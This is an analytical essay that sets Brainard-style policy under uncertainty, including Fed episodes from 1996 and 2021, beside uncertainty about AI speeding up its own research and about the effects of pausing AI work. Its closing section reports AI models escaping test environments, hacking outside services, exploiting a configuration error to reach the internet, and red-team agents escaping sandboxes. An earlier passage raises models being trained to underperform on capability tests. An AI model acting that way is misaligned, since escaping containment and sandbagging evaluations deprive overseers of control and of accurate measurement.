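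The tilt worked less well once the Fed began to announce it immediately, in May 1999. Investors took each tilt as a forecast of the next move, although more than half of the recent tilts toward tightening had not led to a rate rise. The committee replaced the tilt within a year. When a central bank says it will act if something happens, people may overlook the condition.

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy of forgoing preemptive rate rises and letting inflation run above 2 percent for a time. Inflation had been mostly below 2 percent for a decade, and officials thought that earlier preemptive rises had reduced employment. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, and inflation reached 9.1 percent that June. The Atlantic Council calls the Fed's patience in 2021 a mistake.

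Several differences between the two episodes were visible at the time. In 1996–98 inflation fell while the Fed waited, so each month's data supported waiting for another month. In 2021 inflation was rising, but the Fed's strategy made that a weaker reason to act. The Fed had adopted the strategy in response to years of low inflation, and Cieslak and colleagues conclude that its promises of low rates made the strategy's escape clauses harder to use. In the bond market, the term premium had fallen under Greenspan's tilts, but it rose from late 2020, and by mid-2022 it had made its largest increase since 1994. Cieslak and colleagues attribute the rise partly to investors' fears that the Fed would make a mistake.

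The starting points also differed. In 1996 the Fed's rate was above 5 percent, more than 3 points higher than core inflation, so waiting meant keeping policy fairly firm. In 2021 the rate was near zero and below inflation, so waiting meant continuing to stimulate the economy. As inflation rose, an unchanged rate provided even more stimulus. Waiting was therefore much riskier in 2021.

In both periods the Fed misjudged how much the economy could produce. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* compares early estimates of the output gap with current ones for 111 quarters since 1993. The estimates were revised up or down by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the early estimate had the wrong sign. Every early estimate from 2002 to 2014 showed too much spare capacity or too little overheating. So did every one from 2021 through the inflation surge, when the estimates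 showed spare capacity that probably did not exist. In 1996, Greenspan had succeeded by distrusting an estimate that erred in the other direction.

Officials in 2021 had reason to distrust these estimates, since Powell's 2018 speech had mainly been about how unreliable such benchmarks are. They had also heard objections to the strategy. In February 2021, before the surge, Hetzel argued that the Fed had drawn the wrong lesson from the previous decade, and that its preemptive rate rises had helped keep the economy stable. His criticism did not depend on a forecast of 9 percent inflation. The size of the surge was much harder to foresee, because it also reflected disrupted supply chains and, from February 2022, the effects of the war in Ukraine on energy and food prices.

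The 9.1 percent figure therefore overstates the harm from waiting. By the San Francisco Fed's estimates, a rate rise in mid-2021 would have had its main effect on inflation between mid-2022 and mid-2024. It could have done little to lower the June 2022 peak, though it might have brought inflation down faster afterward and reduced the need for steep rate rises. The case against waiting in 2021 is that officials could see at the time that inflation was rising, policy was still very loose and the strategy discouraged them from responding.

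Greenspan's success was partly luck. If productivity had not improved, the same patience might have let inflation rise, although Powell argued that the danger was limited because people trusted the Fed to bring inflation back down. Waiting was fairly safe because inflation data came out every month, the Fed had named the sign that would make it act, and it could act within weeks. A government that waited for clearer signs of self-accelerating AI would need equivalents of all three.

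Money and Banking suggests another way to deal with unreliable estimates, which is to respond to changes in economic activity rather than to its estimated distance from normal (the output gap). In 1999 Athanasios Orphanides found that early estimates of changes in the output gap were about ten times as accurate as estimates of its level. But policymakers who follow this rule still have to know how fast the economy can grow, so the rule helps less when a new technology changes that growth rate.

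### How central bankers invoke Brainard's result

In the 2018 speech, Powell used Brainard's result to help explain why the Fed was raising rates gradually. He said that doctors who are unsure how strong a medicine is should start with a somewhat smaller dose. He added that Brainard did not think this was always true, and he gave two important exceptions in which doing too little is worse than doing too much.

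The first arises when a central bank is trying to avoid a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period at the zero lower bound. The second arises when people begin to lose confidence that inflation will return to target, and expecting a weak response erodes that confidence further. Powell said that "We will do whatever it takes" is likely to be more effective in a crisis than a promise of cautious steps toward doing whatever it takes. He saw neither danger at the time of the speech. Unemployment was 3.9 percent, inflation was near 2 percent, and he found no clear sign that inflation was accelerating.

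Mario Draghi promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and made his remark about tiny steps in a dark room seven years later. The two remarks are compatible if the first was for a crisis and the second for ordinary uncertainty. But in March 2019 the European Central Bank's deposit rate was already slightly below zero and inflation in the euro area had been too low for years, conditions close to Powell's two exceptions. The dark room metaphor also leaves out the risk of standing still or moving slowly, which would be dangerous if the room were on fire.

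In 2026, Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of India's central bank, invoked the "Brainard principle of attenuation" to defend a cautious response to a jump in energy prices (BasisPoint Insight, *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?*, 2026). He said that central banks should not overreact to price rises that may be temporary, and should respond once inflation spreads to wages, transport costs and expectations. The article also reports that critics cited Dupraz and colleagues' work on the cautiousness bias, and a report in which Soumya Kanti Ghosh, an economist at the State Bank of India, urged forceful action against dangers that would do great damage.

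Malhotra's conclusion may be right, but it depends more on a forecast that the energy shock will fade than on Brainard's result about uncertain policy effects. If the shock will fade within months and a rate rise takes a year or more to work, the central bank should respond little even if it knows exactly what effect the rise would have. If the bank is unsure whether the shock will fade, it faces uncertainty about persistence, which usually calls for a stronger response. Malhotra allowed for this danger by promising to watch for signs that inflation was spreading. Like Greenspan's strategy, his approach works only if those signs appear early enough for the bank to act on them.

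The Fed does not seem to follow Brainard's result consistently. Cieslak and colleagues report that its officials respond more strongly to inflation when they are more uncertain about it. Officials also often deal with uncertainty by leaving the rate unchanged but adopting a tilt toward raising or lowering it. A study that looked only at rate changes would record this as doing nothing. Of 72 instructions between 1987 and 1998 that left policy unchanged, 27 leaned toward tightening and 17 toward easing.

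### Greenspan's example in the AI boom

In 2026 a dispute arose over whether the Fed should be as patient about raising interest rates during the AI investment boom as Greenspan had been. The dispute is about interest rates, not the pace of AI. After Greenspan died in June, Karl Smith argued in CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* that official statistics record the cost of AI investment before they capture the efficiency it brings, and that the Fed could choke off the investment by raising rates too soon. The Atlantic Council warned that such patience could repeat the mistake of 2021, since consumer prices had risen 4.2 percent in the year to May. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair, has said that higher productivity may let the economy grow faster with less inflation. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls this a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding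 to inflation. Some of Warsh's colleagues share the concern, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026), and two of the twelve voters wanted a rate rise in October. Money and Banking use Brainard's result to argue for small steps until the evidence is clearer and decisive action after that. They add that the zero lower bound is no objection to this approach now because rates are far above it, although the Fed has less room to cut than it needed in 2007 and 2008. They also find that AI has so far added mainly to demand, through spending on data centers and chips, and that the recent rise in productivity began too early for this investment to have caused it. The comparison with Greenspan is weakest on inflation, which was low and falling while he waited. In October 2026 Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's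 Press Conference Opening Statement*, acknowledged that inflation had been above target for close to six years.

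## How strongly AI speeds up AI research, and how uncertain that is

Economists often model technological progress with a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. The growth rate depends on how much research people do and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

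Here A is AI capability, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to more research. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the growth rate of A. If λ is below 1, extra research adds less, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter unless research input rises.

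Better AI systems can do more of the research that improves AI, whereas in most industries better technology does not by itself supply more researchers. If research input grows in proportion to A, then A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Five doublings multiply A by 32. The growth rate doubles over that period if λ − β is 0.2, because 32^0.2 is 2, and halves if λ − β is −0.2. The table assumes that A starts at 1 and that the first doubling takes a year in every case.

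| λ − β | Growth rate after five doublings | A after two years | A after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Doubled | 4.5 | 183 |
| 0 | Unchanged | 4 | 32 |
| −0.2 | Halved | 3.7 | 16 |

After two years, the values in the top and bottom rows are still within about 12 percent of the middle row's, but after five years the top row's value is more than eleven times the bottom row's. In the top row, the formula would make A infinite in less than eight years, so something it leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

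### Why research input may not keep up

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. Suppose research input is the square root of the product of AI labor and experimental computing power. If AI labor grows in proportion to A but computing power stays fixed, research input grows only with the square root of A, and the exponent falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.1, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. If more thinking cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI labor eventually adds nothing. Attempts to estimate how far it can replace them have been inconclusive. Experiments also take time, and designing a training run faster does not shorten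 the run itself.

People can hold up research too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the speed of the whole. If AI made 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only about 3.6 times as fast.

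AI may also use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had already optimized the training heavily, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent of speed cost them about $2,500 in labor. The AI models could spend up to $10,000 each but made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Agents might do better on newer problems, where people haven't already found most of the easy improvements.

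Even a real acceleration may be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Once AI has improved the parts of the process it is good at, the other parts limit further progress. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so progress could stall if computing power stopped growing.

More capable systems can bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. If laboratories can buy computing power fast enough, a shortage of experiments won't necessarily stop an acceleration.

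### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test is stricter than asking whether AI has made progress faster.

In their version of the model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score.

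The calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling research effort triples efficiency in the long run.
- Across past models, tripling training compute goes with a gain of about 7 points on the index, and they assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect.
- To close the loop, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point.

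The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. Dividing the two percentages, before rounding, gives a loop strength of 0.56. The loop would sustain itself at any strength above 1.

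That result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. The table shows how the loop strength changes if everything else stays the same. The last row uses another estimate they cite, that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, and assumes that AI multiplies only that part of research effort.

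| Gain over 16 index points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort quadruples | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Staff productivity quadruples, but pay is a third of costs | 0.19 | 0.39 |

These examples are illustrative and not equally well supported, but they show that changing one number can push the loop past the threshold. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

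According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of this kind and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out, because research input could grow fast enough to compensate.

The loop may also be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger recent gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the group called the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration."

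### How much of the work AI does

Developers publish many figures on how much research AI does, but these do not measure how much faster progress has become. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index that rates its research tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without a human. AI "leads" a task at level 4, which means it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of the work under close human direction, but none was at level 5.

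IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its own work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise since February is so large that moderate rating errors would not erase it, but the exact share is much less certain.

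OpenAI's figures also measure use rather than speed. A company chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers presumably get something for this spending, but they may be using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped because they weren't worth a person's time.

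Staff surveys come closer to measuring speed, but they rely on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. In October, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

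Even if the employees were right, the company would not be making progress 12 times as fast. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, as in the last row of the table above, making labor 12 times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 2.3.

### How much faster progress has become

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public report could easily have thought that the company was further from a doubling than it believed it was.

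Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

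The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or it may tune its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals do.

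METR could not measure AI's share of the speed-up directly. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's index, in which Claude led almost none of the research as late as February, although AI could already have helped in smaller ways.

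METR warned that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. But further automation could soon speed up progress more than past data suggest.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company was concerned that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this choice in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it "hard to say exactly how much"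 AI was speeding up research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR took no payment from the company, and its assessment is still the best outside evidence available. But it covers only one developer, and the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

METR also reviewed the August risk report. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic failed to recognize the crossing, and a policymaker with less access to the data would probably miss it too.

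### Has the feedback become self-sustaining?

AI can double the pace of algorithmic progress even if each round of feedback is weaker than the last. Suppose staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, and each extra unit of algorithmic progress leads to s more units, where s is the loop strength. Those lead to s² more, and so on. If s is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without AI's help. It doubles with a loop strength of 0.5, triples with two thirds, and reaches ten times the original pace with 0.9. If s is above 1, the pace never settles.

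The pace of Anthropic's algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, because METR found that training compute was not growing faster, and growth in compute accounted for part of the earlier progress. But a twofold or threefold speed-up could be close to the most that weak feedback can produce, or it could be an early stage of strong feedback. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the pace is still rising, and by how much, after accounting for growth in computing power and staff, and a year of faster scores from one company is too short a record to show that.

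Evidence from OpenAI points toward weaker feedback. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examined the longest tasks, measured by the time a person would need, that AI could complete inside the company with 80 percent reliability. From June to October, their length grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at everyday research, where goals are less clear and success is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in easily checked work is more likely than one across all capabilities. If AI research depends mainly on easily checked work, feedback could become strong there while progress elsewhere stays slow.

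Public scores may also lag behind actual progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in June that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models show at most a single jump, and that sustained acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. Estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, in a September document on one of its models, to 1.7 and then to METR's 1.9. Because part of the rise came from adding newer models rather than from a change in the same measurement, the three figures do not form a trend.

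*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in late November OpenAI published a different kind of measure, which shows how well its models predict text after the first stage of training and how this has improved over time. Unlike a benchmark, this measure has no fixed set of questions for models to master. But it covers only one stage of development, and outsiders again depend on the company's own figures.

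Forecasters disagree widely. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are not directly comparable, because bottlenecks could still slow a fully automated laboratory, and progress could triple without full automation.

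METR's November findings led some forecasters to expect faster progress. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI fully automates its own research in 2027 somewhat below half, and reported that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it more likely. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times during the investigation and it had little confidence in that conclusion. Experts may not agree before the result is obvious. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

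### An uncertain feedback coefficient

In monetary terms, policymakers are uncertain about the feedback coefficient, and 1 again separates growing from fading. For AI, the equivalent is the factor by which the growth rate changes each time capability doubles, which is 2^(λ − β) in the simple model. It is about 1.15 in the top row of the first table and 0.87 in the bottom row. Current evidence does not show whether it is above or below 1. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that fading is more likely, but given the pace at Anthropic, self-acceleration remains possible.

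This uncertainty also raises the average forecast. If the top and bottom rows are equally likely, the average coefficient is almost exactly 1, but average capability after five years is about 100 times the starting level, compared with 32 times in the middle row. This is because the fast case raises the average far more than the slow case lowers it. A policymaker who used only the average coefficient in the model would expect too little progress. Whether uncertain feedback also calls for a stronger response is a separate question.

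How strongly AI speeds up AI research is harder to estimate than the persistence of inflation, for which central banks have decades of public data. The strength of this feedback may have changed within a year, and AI developers hold most of the evidence.

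## How uncertain the effect of slowing AI is

The record of deliberately slowing AI consists mainly of a few company pauses in 2026, each planned to last days or weeks. For a restriction to work, it has to slow AI progress, and slower progress has to reduce the danger. Policymakers know something about the first effect but much less about the second. Slowing down could even increase the danger by helping less careful developers or storing up a burst of faster progress for later.

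### What each instrument would slow

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, June 2026) compares restrictions on data centers, on research, on training individual models and on using finished ones. Limits on data centers are the bluntest because they would hold back ordinary uses of AI as much as research, including specialized, low-risk scientific systems such as AlphaFold.

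A pause on large training runs has a narrower target, but final training uses only a small part of a laboratory's research computing, so researchers could keep improving their algorithms with the rest. The pause would still slow them somewhat, because some improvements show up only in very large runs.

felipecalerof therefore prefers to limit the computing power that each company may use for research. Companies would face a hard cap, a tax that rises steeply as they approach it, and a separate cap on single training runs in case they try to pour their whole allowance into one model. The hard cap suits dangers that appear suddenly past some threshold, and the tax suits harms that grow smoothly. The tax lets the most valuable research continue, but it weakens as AI becomes more profitable and companies grow willing to pay more.

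The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for the American government:

- A full pause, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- An age limit, under which only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
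- A cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the access of an employee.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that disguised other research as safety work would then be paying for research that also benefits every competitor.

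The risk cap comes closest to the real goal but depends on numbers that assessors can only estimate subjectively. In the project's example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If each company's risk is 1 percent a month, their combined risk is about 42 percent, compared with the 75 percent assumed at full speed. But if the companies took 36 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 66 percent. To keep the total from rising, a regulator would have to tighten the monthly cap as the transition lengthened.

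Governments could also tie restrictions to a capability threshold, such as a score on the Epoch index. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A threshold works only if regulators can measure capability, and companies might train their models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of cheating.

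### From a restriction to a slower pace

Suppose a rule cuts the computing power a company can use for experiments to a tenth. In the simple model, where research input is the square root of AI labor times computing power, the pace of progress falls by half if λ is 0.6. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all and λ is 1, the pace falls by 90 percent. If a policymaker gave the two cases equal odds, the expected cut would be 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard deviation is about 0.29 times the mean, so Brainard's formula would trim the response by only 8 percent. This example is illustrative and assumes that the company obeys the rule, but it suggests that uncertainty about how much the rule would slow progress is a weak reason for a smaller response.

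An age limit, which bans the use of the newest models in research, would change little if those models hardly help but slow progress a great deal if they do most of the research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the rule would have its largest effect where acceleration is fastest and most dangerous, and people who doubt that AI will accelerate itself would have little reason to object. In Brainard's terms, the gap and the policy effect move together, which can justify a larger response than certainty equivalence implies. By contrast, the project expects fixed shares of computing power to gain most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when the time is less useful.

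### What the extra time could achieve

Safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith bases the case for slowing AI on this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, arguing that if researchers cannot make the next generation of AI safe before it arrives, they need it to arrive later. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

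Companies could also use the time to secure their models. The AI Futures Project judges that American laboratories are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so a company that raced to build a superhuman system might soon have it stolen. A company that slowed its research while improving its security could end up with a longer effective lead. An age limit would also give the public access to new models before companies used them for research, so outsiders would have a chance to find problems.

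But a slowdown also delays benefits, such as new medicines. Carlsmith estimates how much a year's delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would remove both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects the first few years of extra safety research to achieve this easily, though perhaps not if the delay lasts decades. Nick Bostrom considered only people alive today and was less willing to wait, concluding that even a well-run slowdown should generally last a few years at most.

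These figures give the break-even effect, not an estimate of how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. The extra time helps little if nobody uses it well. felipecalerof warns that lingering near dangerous capabilities without preparing for them could do harm, because thieves would have longer to steal the models and more developers would catch up.

### Rivals who keep going

A developer that slows alone lets others catch up, and they may be less careful. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn so much from American models and algorithms. The gaps within the United States are smaller. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the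 leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart."

A national law would slow every American company at once, and the government could lift it if China came close. But a cap on only the largest developers would let the others narrow the gap. A freeze on everyone would preserve the current ranking, which is why one analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) questioned Anthropic's motives for wanting the option of a pause.

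Rivals may also have reason to slow down. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country whose rival is racing has a case for racing too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back is probably better. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, and a credible offer to slow down could change the outcome. This reasoning doesn't hold if the rival thinks the danger is imaginary.

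Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, built small models of such races and found that whether the careful side should race or focus on safety depends on which plausible numbers are assumed. In one model, AI built without any safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent spends everything on speed. The careful side should still put all its effort into safety, because half the benefit of that work reaches the opponent, who will then probably win with a safer system.

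### Progress that rebounds

Chips and algorithms keep improving during a training pause. This unused progress, called an overhang, could make AI advance faster than usual once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause delays everything by six months. In the other, progress catches up to where it would have been without the pause. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two.

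The rebound matters most near what felipecalerof calls a critical window, the range of capabilities just short of serious danger in which preparation is most useful. Suppose AI would normally take 12 months to cross this window. The table shows how long crossing it would take after a six-month pause. In the last column, progress runs at one and a half times its old pace until it has caught up.

| Start of the six-month pause | Months in the window if progress resumes at the old pace | Months in the window if progress rebounds |
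|---|---|---|
| 18 months before the window | 12 | 12 |
| 6 months before the window | 12 | 8 |
| As the window opens | 18 | 14 |

The same pause can add six months of useful time or remove four. Policymakers who start one today may not know whether the window opens now or in six months, or whether progress will rebound. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average gain is one month, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 months, and Brainard's formula would cut the response by more than nine tenths. If policymakers knew that the window was opening now, the average gain would be four months, with a standard deviation of two, and the formula would cut the response by only a fifth. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the formula assumes that each unit of policy has the same average effect, which is only roughly true of a pause.

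felipecalerof's answer to the rebound is a slowdown that lasts until AI has passed through the window. If AI advanced at half speed all the way, it would spend 24 months there wherever the window lay. A long slowdown might also weaken demand for new chips and so slow the growth of the overhang. But it has to survive politically, and enforcement becomes harder each year as it gets cheaper to break through the limit and the reward for doing so rises.

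### Work that moves out of sight

Companies might respond to a limit by relabeling research as customer service or splitting into several firms. Auditors could check for relabeling by subtracting the computing power that customers use from the total a company owns. A large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments, which is why felipecalerof proposes a separate cap on training.

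Secret projects abroad are a more serious problem. Anthropic has conceded that countries can hide training runs more easily than missile silos. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a secret project needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Given the estimate's margin of error, 5 to 14 months per halving, the project with a tenth could take anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.9 years.

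Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since experiments also need computing power. They might also improve faster if AI does more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous projects for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

Surveillance strict enough to find every hidden project would also be dangerous. Carlsmith's main worry about slowing AI is that international enforcement could concentrate power in one country or one joint project. Domestic rules carry less of this risk because a regulator can approve or forbid new AI systems without owning any, just as aviation regulators certify planes they don't build. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator between them.

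### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Developer and start | Work held back | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended by August 18, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 |
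| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned to last until January |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one as it secured them. Smaller training runs continued throughout. In mid-August,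 many runs involving Astra, its next major model, were still on hold until safer systems were ready. New monitoring software was using about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, so part of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached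 the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training.

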